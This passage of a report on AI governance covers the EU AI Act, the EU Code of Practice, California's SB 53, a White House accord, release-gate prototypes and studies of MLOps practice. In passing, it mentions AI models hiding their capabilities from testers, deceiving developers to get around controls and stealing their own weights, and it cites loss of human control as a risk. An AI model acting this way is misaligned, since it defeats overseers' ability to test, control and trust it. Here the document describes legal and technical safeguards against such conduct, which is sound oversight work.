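Article 9 leaves a small gap in this loop because it requires measures against the risks that the provider identified in its initial analysis, but does not expressly require them for risks found through monitoring. This probably matters little, because the article also requires regular review, and a risk found through monitoring is a known risk by the next review. The article's limited scope may matter more, since the provider has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Problems in how a deployer organises its staff may therefore fall outside the provider's duty.

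Article 17 connects the provider's duties by requiring it to write down how often it tests, how it monitors and reports incidents, what records it keeps and which managers and staff are responsible for each task. Financial institutions can meet most of these requirements through the governance rules they already follow, but not those on risk management, monitoring and incident reporting. The law firm CMS describes a draft European standard that turns Article 17 into controls an organisation can implement and audit. Once the EU adopts and cites the standard, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

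### The new dates

Hardly any of these duties apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems. It moved that deadline to 2 December 2027 and set a deadline of 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, as White & Case explain in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The delay gives companies time to understand technical standards and guidelines, many of which are still unfinished.

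Read literally, the duty to monitor has applied since 2 August 2026 because it was not postponed. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, whereas the monitoring duty is in Article 72, which is in Chapter IX. The duty has little practical effect, though, because the omnibus postponed the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which would give providers of stand-alone systems three months to use them.

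### The EU Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter.

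Each company that signs the Code writes a framework describing how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. It gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Then, before releasing a model, the company goes through a full cycle of assessment.

Every developer must first consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. It then adds any other systemic risks it finds, taking into account monitoring data, incidents and near misses, including those of similar models. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

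In the analysis, the developer uses these scenarios to model the routes to harm, run evaluations and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be. They must also try to keep the model from hiding what it can do. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside testers must also evaluate the model, unless it is no riskier than a suitable reference model or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. If the search fails, the developer must treat the lack of an outside test as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

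To decide whether the risks are acceptable, the developer compares the results with the risk tiers it has defined in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, it must define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. It also leaves a safety margin, since tests may understate the model's abilities and people may get around its safeguards. The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations, and repeat the risk identification, analysis and acceptance decision.

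This is more demanding than the bank's re-test, which repeated only the test that had failed. A developer following the Code would also have to reassess which risks the changed model poses. That step might have led the bank to consider joint accounts.

The Code largely lets developers choose their own mitigations. A developer might filter the training data, train the model to refuse some requests or give users access in stages. But its safeguards must withstand deliberate attack, and its evaluations must check that they do. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, against theft by outsiders, staff or the model itself.

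The developer then sends the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons for proceeding, the relevant test results, any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let officials check the developer's interpretation of the scores. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons would no longer hold. The developer must repeat the assessment and update the report if one of these conditions occurs, and before releasing any deliberate change that materially undermines its reasons. Even if neither happens, it must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

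The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, and may receive the full version up to 15 business days later. The Code contains no step at which the office approves a release.

After release, the developer reports serious incidents in which its model was directly or indirectly involved. The time limit runs from when the developer learns of the model's involvement:

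| Consequence | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

The final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, adds the root cause, including any mitigation that failed or that someone bypassed. The developer must investigate incidents to inform its risk assessment, so it can use this report in the next assessment cycle as well as submit it to the authorities.

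Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility for this process within the company. One way to meet it is to have a board committee oversee the process while the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work but must not run research or product development. A head of internal audit, or someone similar, gives the board assurance, meaning a check on whether the whole process is adequate. The Code calls for outside assurance only "as appropriate", so a company could rely mostly on its own auditors.

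The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, require mitigations, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover and have a model withdrawn. It reports that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code, and says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The Commission would therefore probably discuss a skipped step with the developer before imposing a fine.

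### California's Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and is strictest for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property, so it does not cover a bank assistant that leaks addresses.

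*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds, chooses mitigations based on its assessments, and reviews those assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must follow its own framework, but the law does not specify the thresholds or the mitigations. A developer can therefore face a penalty for skipping a second round of tests after a mitigation only if it promised those tests in its framework.

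Developers may also change their frameworks, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It seems that a developer could raise a threshold, release a model under it and publish the change a few weeks later. It would be hard to hide this entirely, because the developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release. For large developers, the report summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

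Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most reportable incidents involve actual injury or catastrophic harm, but developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Unlike the EU Code, the Act does not expressly require a new risk assessment after an incident. It leaves developers to describe what would make them update their frameworks.

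Only the state's attorney general can sue over breaches, for up to $1 million each. The EU's maximum fine for a company with revenue of $500 million would be about $15 million. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". The law does protect employees who manage catastrophic safety risks if they report violations. This matters because the law requires no audit, so an employee may be the only person who can tell that a published summary describes a test that was never run.

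### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments between AI companies and President Trump (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

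The companies have agreed to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may have to begin with each company's own rules. That would make their findings hard to compare.

The government's record on openness is also mixed. It worked on a separate, voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the details. In a coalition letter the next month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to publish them. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell what a completed federal review means.

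### Thresholds, evidence and penalties

| Regime | Who sets the threshold | Who sees the evidence | What follows if a company skips a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | The provider, before testing | Authorities and, for some systems, notified bodies | Little before December 2027; possible penalties after that |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, in a framework that the AI Office can read | The AI Office in detail; the public in summary, where needed | Talks first, then possible orders, fines or withdrawal of the model |
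| California's Act | The developer, in a published framework | The public in summary; a state office for incidents and internal use | A possible lawsuit, with up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Open until the minimum standards appear | Outside auditors whom the company hires | No legal penalty under the accord, which is voluntary |

Neither the EU nor California sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so a company can comply while accepting a risk that most people would refuse. The EU Code protects best against this because the developer must justify its risk tiers to an authority that can demand access to the model. California relies more on readers of the published framework, who can object to a lax threshold but usually cannot see the test results behind it.

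### Paperwork and records

A fair objection is that these duties reward companies more for keeping good records than for making good decisions. An inspector can easily check that someone signed a test report, but needs time and expertise to judge the quality of the test. California's approach may also encourage companies to make vague promises, because they are less likely to violate a vague framework than a precise one.

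*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* criticises the usual approach to logging, which covers events such as inputs, outputs and errors. It argues that many serious failures arise from how people and the system interact, for example when nobody is sure who should check a result. If a loan officer approves every recommendation without reading it, an accurate log could still show nothing wrong.

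One reason for the duties is that, without record-keeping, information about the events before an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of it, according to the EU Code. California's legislators made a related point about voluntary reporting, finding that the major developers already published frameworks but did not all report consistently or in enough detail.

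Records also make it harder to misrepresent past work. If the bank had kept a dated test plan, an investigator could establish that it had never tested joint accounts, even if its staff remembered otherwise. Even a poor plan would have this benefit, which on balance makes the duties worth having, but it depends on someone reading the files. In 2025 the chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter backed a call to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff. California's Act requires a state office to review incident reports but assigns no office to check transparency reports against the assessments they summarise.

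It is too early to know how much these laws change companies' decisions, although New York City's older law on auditing hiring software offers some evidence about compliance. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. These reports may show what kinds of incident occur, but not which company skipped which stage.

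## Prototypes that build the checks into the software pipeline

The EU and California let companies choose their own thresholds, but a threshold only matters if something stops a release that misses it. Software teams have long automated that step for ordinary code, and researchers are now adding governance checks to the same kind of pipeline, mostly in prototypes.

### How code normally reaches users

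A software team keeps its code in a shared repository that records every change. When a programmer at the invented bank edits the assistant's look-up tool, a server builds the new version and runs the team's tests on it. If the tests pass and a colleague approves, the edit joins the main version, and further automated steps install it for customers. Engineers call this sequence a pipeline. Teams that train their own models add steps for preparing data, training the model and evaluating it.

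The team can make some tests compulsory. However, *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a design for keeping evidence of what AI agents did, warns that the code-hosting service GitHub treats a skipped check as satisfied. Suppose the bank's engineers save time by running the privacy test only when the look-up tool changes. If they then edited the assistant's instructions, the test would be skipped and the release would go ahead. The design therefore makes the check fail whenever its evidence is missing.

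### From a legal clause to a stored record

Nweke and Yeng (2026), who study AI systems for verifying identity, turn legal duties into policy-as-code in four linked steps, according to Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*. They start from a legal obligation, choose a technical control to meet it, write an executable check for the control and store the result as evidence. The pipeline can block a model if this evidence is missing or fails verification. For a bank's credit-scoring model, which EU law treats as high-risk, one such chain might look like this:

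| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Article 12 of the AI Act: the system must be able to log events automatically |
| Control | The scoring service writes a log entry for every application |
| Executable check | Before each release, a script submits 100 made-up applications and counts the entries |
| Evidence | A dated, signed record of the count and the version tested |

An auditor can follow the chain in either direction, from the law to the record or from the record back to the law.

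That clause is easy to encode because the log entries either exist or do not. Article 15 of the Act is harder, since it asks for "appropriate levels" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without giving a number. *Governance-as-Code* makes the provider declare one:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the robustness the provider claims in its technical file, the tolerance is the largest drop the provider will accept, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard. Suppose a provider claims its system resists 95% of attacks, accepts a drop of three percentage points and uses a floor of 90%. The threshold is then 92%, and a new version that resists 91% fails. The software stores all three inputs with their sources so that an assessor can dispute them. A provider can still lower its threshold by claiming less in the technical file, though never below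 the floor. The floor therefore needs to come from outside the company, and many of the EU standards that could supply it are unfinished.

A different weakness of the framework's bias check is that running fewer tests makes it easier to pass. The check holds a request fixed, varies the customer's implied age, income, region or gender, and compares the answers on eight measurable features, such as how often they include a disclaimer. The system passes if none of the eight shows a statistically significant difference, and small samples rarely produce one. Under the rule of three, running fewer tests makes passing harder, because a small sample leaves a high upper limit on the failure rate.

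*Governance-as-Code* has 43 checks and was evaluated on two companies' systems. The first was an advisory chatbot that handled 12,000 queries a day, in which a team of lawyers and engineers had found eight problems in 72 hours of work. One problem was that staff reviewed only 50 answers a day, far too few to detect a modest fall in quality. The checks found the same eight problems in 18 hours, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures the software flagged. On the second system, which wrote marketing copy, the checks found all four problems that the manual review had found. These results are encouraging for a first trial, but two systems are very few, and the paper does not report how many flagged failures were false alarms.

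### When the evidence is missing

A fail-closed gate blocks a release when evidence is missing. Butt and colleagues (2026) apply this rule during data preparation, training, validation, release and operation, as Nirujan and colleagues describe. A model moves to the next step only if the required evidence exists and satisfies the policy, and the pipeline keeps the signed records.

A gate can do more than release or block. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a design for assistants that answer from retrieved documents, has four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and "not evaluable". Missing evidence can lead to manual review or "not evaluable", but never to promotion. The team decides whether a failure on each metric blocks the release, sends it to a reviewer or only appears in the report, but the team cannot downgrade a fixed list of critical findings, which includes exposed personal data.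 *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) similarly lets a gate quarantine a model file whose origin is in doubt.

Other designs tighten the controls as the risk rises. Eraganeni (2026), also in the review by Nirujan and colleagues, requires fairness tests, checks on how well people can explain the model's decisions, and human approval for high-risk systems, while low-risk systems go through a lighter process. This saves effort but gives teams a reason to describe their systems as low-risk. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, address this by making the risk classification a compulsory check with its own signed record. The record includes a hash of the system's stated use and risk tier, which works like a digital fingerprint. If a team lowers the tier, the hash no longer matches and the check blocks the release.

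Nirujan and colleagues describe what Nweke and Yeng, Butt and colleagues, and Eraganeni built, but not how they tested it. These summaries are therefore evidence that such gates can be designed, but they provide little information about how well the gates work.

### A release gate for the bank's assistant

The following rule combines these ideas for the bank. Most of the conditions on evidence come from Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, and the upper bound is the 95% limit on the failure rate that the bank calculated earlier.

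```
function release_gate(candidate, register, policy, today):
    if register is missing or empty:
        return BLOCK

    problems = empty list

    for each risk in register:
        result = newest test result for risk

        if result does not exist:
            problem = "no test result"
        else if result.signer is not an authorised tester:
            problem = "wrong signer"
        else if result.system_hash != candidate.system_hash:
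            problem = "result is for another version"
        else if today - result.date > policy.max_age:
            problem = "result is too old"
        else if upper_bound(result.failures, result.tests) > risk.threshold:
            problem = "failure rate may be too high"
        else:
            go to the next risk

        exception = exception for this risk and candidate.system_hash
        if exception does not exist
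                or exception.approver is not authorised
                or exception.expiry < today:
            add risk and problem to problems

    if problems is empty:
        return RELEASE
    return BLOCK with problems
```

Suppose the register has three entries: leaks to impersonators, leaks through mixed-up sessions and leaks through joint accounts. By 20 February the bank has completed 3,000 tests for each entry without a failure. It submits one version on 1 March and, after the developer replaces the underlying model, another on 10 April.

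| Check | 1 March | 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| Does a result exist for each mapped risk? | Yes, for all three | Yes, for all three |
| Did an authorised tester sign it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it belong to this exact version? | Yes | No, to the March version |
| Is it at most 90 days old? | Yes, 9 days | Not reached |
| Is the upper bound at or below 0.1%? | Yes, 0.0998% | Not reached |
| Who approved an exception? | None needed | The product manager, but only the chief risk officer may |
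| Decision | Release | Block |

In April the results are only 49 days old, so a gate that checked just their age would let the new version through. The bank's auditors took months to notice the same gap.

The rule still has two flaws. First, it applies to each risk separately, so three risks could each have an upper bound just below 0.1% and still add up to a leak rate of almost 0.3%. The bank could divide its limit among the three risks, but it would then need about 9,000 clean tests for each.

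The gate's other flaw is that it reads only the newest result. An assistant that leaks data in 0.1% of conversations would complete 3,000 tests without a failure about one time in twenty. A team that repeated the run 14 times would have a roughly even chance of at least one clean result, which it could then submit. To prevent this, the bank should store every run and have the gate pool the results. *Assay* (2026), a design for software that AI helps to write, has a related safeguard. Its gate rejects a release if the evidence includes fewer tests than before, unless a person has approved the reduction.

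### Tying a result to a version

The version check uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing even one comma produces a different one. The bank can hash the assistant's instructions, code and settings, then hash the list of those hashes to get a single hash for the whole system. The testing software stores this hash with each result and adds a digital signature, which identifies the signer and reveals any later edit.

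The bank has no copy of the model to hash, so it has to use the developer's version identifier. If the developer changed the model without changing the identifier, the bank would not notice. The gate also needs to run whenever the identifier changes, even if the bank's own engineers have not submitted anything.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla have the policy list the files and settings each check depends on. The gate accepts a check's old result as long as nothing on that check's list has changed. They avoid hashing the whole system because, although that is safe, correcting a typo on a help screen would needlessly invalidate 9,000 tests.

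They tried nine ways of getting a bad release past a prototype of this gate, such as editing a failed result, reusing evidence from another deployment and having the model's own team sign the test. The gate stopped eight. A simpler gate, which looked for signed passing results but did not check who had signed them or which version they covered, stopped three. A third gate, which released any system that had passed all its scheduled checks, stopped only one.

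The ninth attempt got past all three gates. Someone had changed how a fairness test defined its groups of people, but the definition was not on the test's list, so the old result still looked valid.

To find out how common such omissions are, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 past changes in 714 public machine-learning projects that use DVC, a tool that re-runs a pipeline step only if something on the step's list has changed. They used ordinary pipeline steps as a proxy for governance checks. Following these lists avoided 83.4% of the work. But in 3.3% of changes, DVC reused at least one result even though code or settings behind it had changed, and 31% of the projects had this problem at least once. Model evaluation steps, whose results matter most to a release gate, were the worst affected.

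Most of these cases were harmless. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 by hand and found a real omission in 36, but only 14 in which the change had plausibly altered the result. They estimate that about 1.2% of all changes left in place a result that a fresh run might have contradicted.

One case comes from the office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024, its staff corrected a line of code that capped estimated home values at 1 instead of making 1 the minimum. The line affected statistics on how evenly the office assesses cheap and expensive homes. The script containing it was missing from the list, so DVC would have kept the old statistics, and a gate would have accepted them. The staff added the missing scripts to the lists that August. In the replay, 83 of the 264 changes before this fix had outdated results, and none of the 141 after it did.

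If software automatically adds the code that each step imports to its list, the share of changes with an outdated result falls from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of steps that have to run rises only from 16.6% to 18.4%. Random re-runs are less effective. If the pipeline re-runs a share *ρ* of the reused checks, an omission that matters in *n* releases goes undetected with probability (1 − *ρ*)ⁿ, which is about 12% for a 10% share and 20 releases. This is enough to show that the lists are unreliable, but repairing them one omission at a time removed at most 22% of the affected changes, because new files kept bringing new omissions.

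### Detecting drift after release

A system can also change without a new release. Engineers use the word drift for a change in its inputs, such as customers asking about different things, or in its behaviour, such as new answers to the same questions. One common measure of input drift, the population stability index, compares the share of inputs in each category when the team tested the system (*e*) with the share now (*a*):

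PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

Suppose questions about joint accounts rise from 10% to 25% of the bank's conversations, while questions about cards fall from 60% to 45% and the rest stay at 30%. The index is then about 0.18, which a common rule of thumb treats as a moderate shift. The bank can conclude that its tests now under-represent a risky topic, but not that the assistant has leaked anything.

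Reda, Taie and Shaheen (2025), in *Hybrid MLOps framework for automated lifecycle management of adaptive phishing detection models*, built a phishing detector that responds to drift automatically. Phishing uses fraudulent messages and websites to trick people into giving away passwords. The system detects drift by combining several statistical measures, including the index above, with changes in how much each feature contributes to the model's decisions. It can then replace an unreliable feature or retrain the model, and analysts can correct its mistakes.

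In a benchmark on large streams of phishing data, the system detected drift within 18 seconds while handling more than 2,300 requests a second, each with a delay of just under 50 milliseconds. Reda and colleagues report that comparable platforms took more than 90 seconds, or 300 seconds with simulated human intervention.

Detection would probably be slower at the bank. At 2,300 requests a second, about 41,000 requests arrive in 18 seconds. The bank's assistant has 100,000 conversations a day, so if a detector needed that many observations, collecting them would take about ten hours. Phishing is also a relatively easy case because public lists of fraudulent sites provide a steady supply of correct answers, while there is no such list of the bank's leaks.

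A team can choose its measures before release. Lewis and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Nirujan and colleagues, introduce artificial drift during development and see which measures best track the loss of performance. A team can also check for changes in files instead of statistics. The advisory chatbot in the *Governance-as-Code* trial used a document collection that its operators rebuilt every week. Over six weeks, three of these rebuilds raised its error rate on a fixed set of 500 questions from 3.2% to 7.1%. Comparing hashes detected the first rebuild. Hashes change with any edit to the documents, even a harmless one, so a mismatch is better used to trigger a new test than to raise an alarm.

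### Turning runtime records into compliance evidence

An auditor who receives millions of log entries from monitoring has to work out which ones relate to which duty. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that labels the records as the system runs. The platform uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Each request produces a trace, made up of smaller records for steps such as a safety check or a call to the model.

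The platform is illustrated with an assistant that helps decide on loans. The developers first register the assistant as high-risk. When an applicant's request arrives, one filter blocks it if it contains an attempt to override the assistant's instructions, and another removes personal details such as email addresses. The platform then records which model answered and adds hashes of the input and output. A reviewer approves or rejects the recommendation, and the platform stores the decision with the reviewer's name and comments. Finally, the platform exports these records as a package labelled with the relevant articles of the AI Act, including those on logging, human oversight and incident reporting.

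The platform also flags model calls made without a safety filter. These calls produce no filter failures in the log, so without the flags the log can look clean.

The loan assistant is only a demonstration. Naik and colleagues do not report how many problems the platform catches or how much time it saves. Most of them work for Algen.AI, which they list alongside the product. They acknowledge that the platform mostly observes and raises alerts, and they leave blocking agents for later versions.

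A hash reveals changes to the exported package only if someone has signed the original hash or stored it elsewhere. Otherwise, anyone who can edit the package can replace the hash too. The platform deletes raw traces after a period that depends on the customer's billing plan, but it keeps the records of human reviews. An auditor could therefore find a record that a reviewer approved a loan recommendation but no trace showing what the reviewer saw.

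### Sending disagreements back to reviewers

Hospitals have gone further in having people review monitoring results, and they do this for tools in live use. The American College of Radiology (ACR) launched a registry called Assess-AI in November 2024 to monitor AI tools that read medical images (ACR, 2024). Hospitals can see how a tool performs over time and compare it with other sites that use the same or similar products. According to ACR's *Assess-AI* page, the registry also tracks the scanner, imaging protocol and software version, so a hospital can check whether a fall in performance followed a new scanner.

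The registry needs a correct answer to compare with each AI result, and hospitals rarely have one ready. ACR uses commercial language models to extract findings from the radiologist's de-identified written report and treats these findings as a stand-in for the correct answer. If the report and the AI result differ, hospital staff can review the case. Their conclusions then feed back into the monitoring, according to Nirujan and colleagues.

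The human review is essential because the stand-in can be wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 scans the AI tool makes 20 mistakes and the language model misreads 30 reports. The registry would show about 50 disagreements, and most of them would come from misread reports. Mistakes that cause no disagreement are harder to find. If a radiologist saw the AI result first and accepted a mistake, the report and the result would agree, and nobody would review the case.

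Radiology Business reported in *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* that four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were signing up. That is more real-world use than a demonstration offers, but the number of participants does not show how often a disagreement led a hospital to change or withdraw a tool.

### Risks that nobody encoded

All of these systems check only what someone has expressed as a rule or a comparison. Failing closed would not have prevented the bank's joint-account leak, because the gate checks for missing evidence about known risks and cannot detect a risk that nobody listed.

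The designers mostly acknowledge the limits of these checks. *Governance-as-Code* states that a pass certifies only the criteria in the software, at the thresholds the provider declared, and cannot replace legal judgement. It also leaves out duties that depend on how a company organises its work, such as quality management. It argues that written thresholds are easier to challenge than an auditor's unwritten judgements. *Assay* aims to guarantee only that the evidence is recent, signed, independently reviewed and at least plausible. The evidence may still be insufficient, because a reviewer can accept a weak set of tests. *AGO AI Quality Gate* describes its gate as a way to pass hard cases to people rather than as a final verdict.

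These replies are reasonable and make a good case for using gates on repetitive work. Software is better than people at noticing that a test result belongs to last month's version. But when a release passes the gate, a manager may wrongly assume that someone has considered the whole system. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla partly address this problem for code, because their planner re-runs every check if a changed file isn't listed in any of them. The bank could do something similar for risks by blocking each release at the gate until a named person has reviewed the register against all complaints and incidents since the last release. The gate could confirm that the review took place, but not that it was done well.

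## Studies of what development teams and organisations do

The prototypes show that software can connect a test result to a release decision. Researchers have mostly read public code or questioned practitioners to find out whether working teams do this.

### A review of 44 studies

The 2026 review by Nirujan and colleagues has the widest scope and also covers several of the prototypes. They searched six databases, found 2,590 records and read 455 papers in full. They kept 29 of these, then added 11 by following citations and four from the programmes of 2026 conferences, for a total of 44.

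The review concludes that existing mechanisms detect, document or govern separate parts of the workflow. Few connect monitoring, provenance (records of where data and models came from), human responsibility and compliance evidence in one loop. "Few" is a judgement, since the review does not count the studies that connect all four. One exception is the radiology registry, where staff review disagreements and feed their conclusions back into the monitoring.

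The choice of papers also involved a lot of judgement. Two reviewers screened them, and at the full-text stage their agreement was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.28. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which the reviewers agreed and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. Suppose each reviewer had initially picked 29 of the 455 papers. They would have agreed on about 88% by chance, mostly by rejecting the same ones. A kappa of 0.28 would then mean that they agreed on 91% of the papers, but that only about nine were on both lists. They settled their disagreements by discussion, but another pair of reviewers could easily have chosen a different set of 44 papers.

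The review only included papers that contributed a mechanism, process or tool, so the collection leans towards designs, and few of the 44 studies follow a system through long use in production. The review is therefore better evidence of what researchers build than of what companies do. Four of the studies are more useful on company practice because they draw on existing projects or conversations with people who run live systems.

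### What public repositories contain

Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026), in *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, examined eight popular frameworks for managing machine-learning models. GitHub listed 53,925 projects that depended on these frameworks. Zampetti and colleagues removed tutorials, projects not written in Python and projects with fewer than ten stars, which left 1,557. They found a framework actually in use in 969 of these. Nirujan and colleagues mistakenly give 53,925 as the number of projects analysed.

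Most of the 969 projects use the frameworks to track experiments. MLflow and Weights & Biases, two tools built mainly for this, account for 847 of the projects. Evidently AI, which checks data and models for problems such as drift, appears in 23 projects, and Deepchecks, a similar tool, in five. The study classes a Weights & Biases feature used in 406 projects as monitoring, but developers use it mainly to follow experiments, not to watch a live system, so a quick count could badly overstate the amount of monitoring.

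Only 24 projects (2.5%) run one of the frameworks in GitHub's automated workflows, where a release gate would normally be. This suggests that few projects use the frameworks to control releases, though the others may still test their models in those workflows with their own scripts.

The exceptions show that small teams can build the link. In one project, a fake-news classifier, the pipeline checks for drift in new data and for falling model performance, then uses the results to start retraining. In another, a script in the automated workflow promotes a chosen model to production.

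Effort may be part of the explanation, since a developer can add MLflow with a few lines of code, while frameworks that organise the whole pipeline require a team to restructure its work. Users also want better connections between the tools. Zampetti and colleagues found repeated calls for integration with release pipelines among 4,386 feature requests that the frameworks' maintainers had dealt with. One user wanted MLflow to start a deployment automatically when someone marked a model as ready for production.

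Auditors need records as well as checks. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, looked for them in 85 GitHub projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security. These teams should be more likely than most to keep evidence on such matters. From 2,937 lines of code that write to a log, the researchers drew a sample of 340:

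| What the line records | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging and general messages | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 48 | 14.1% |
| Performance, such as accuracy | 17 | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

No line in the sample clearly recorded a measure of fairness, privacy or explainability. If none of the unclear lines did either, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.9% for the share of all logging lines that record one, or roughly 26 of the 2,937.

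Some of the projects do calculate such measures; 14 of the 85 call fairness functions, for example. But a developer can compute a fairness score without keeping a record of it. Unless someone saves the score, a later auditor will have no evidence of it. Most of the projects also deal with just one of the four concerns, and only five use libraries for more than one.

Policy-as-code has spread further, though mostly for other purposes. For *An Empirical Study of Policy as Code Adoption, Purpose, and Maintenance*, Opdebeeck, Alfadel and colleagues (2026) collected 10,560 policy files from 499 public repositories. Of the 2,251 rules they could classify in a sample of these files, about 77% concerned cloud services, virtual machines and containers, or security. A typical rule might reject software from an untrusted source. None of their 12 categories covers AI models, which they suggest as a subject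 for new tools.

A policy file has no effect until a person or a system runs it. Of the 70 repositories that the researchers examined closely, about 34% enforced policies when software entered a computing cluster, and 21% did so in the automated pipeline. In 23%, a person had to start the check, often because the repository offered a catalogue of rules for others to use. Four had no visible means of enforcement.

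After adopting policy files, developers rarely edit them. In the median repository, about 2.5% of later changes touched a policy file, and a quarter of the developers had ever edited one. Either stable rules or a lack of review could explain these figures. In a sample of 363 changes to policy files, 21.2% made a policy stricter and 16.3% relaxed one. Because relaxing a rule is an ordinary kind of edit, an organisation that keeps its release thresholds in such files should control who can edit them.

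### What public code cannot show

The largest problem with all three repository studies is that most governance work leaves no trace in public code. A researcher searching GitHub would find none of the invented bank's governance work, because the release gate would be in a private repository, the risk register in another system, and the manager's acceptance of the residual risk perhaps in an email.

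Open-source projects also have different needs. Many have no live service, customers or regulator, so they may lack monitoring because they have nothing to monitor. Zampetti and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why validation and monitoring tools are scarce. Opdebeeck and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for private projects, where they expect some kinds of policy, such as spending limits, to be more common.

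Because of these differences, the studies probably understate what regulated firms do, though nobody can tell by how much. They are more informative about teams that nobody requires to keep evidence, which seem to log little beyond what helps them train and debug a model.

### What practitioners report

Researchers who cannot see private code can question practitioners instead, but they then have to rely on what people say. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Participants described how they noticed problems in real incidents, what they looked at and how they found the cause. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, online communities and their own contacts, so the sample is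 not random and has no response rate.

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. They recruited 63 through social media and direct messages and 28 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Because some recruitment was by public advertisement, there is no meaningful response rate. The sample leans towards small teams, with 67% of respondents in teams of ten or fewer. Respondents living in Pakistan make up 35% of the sample.

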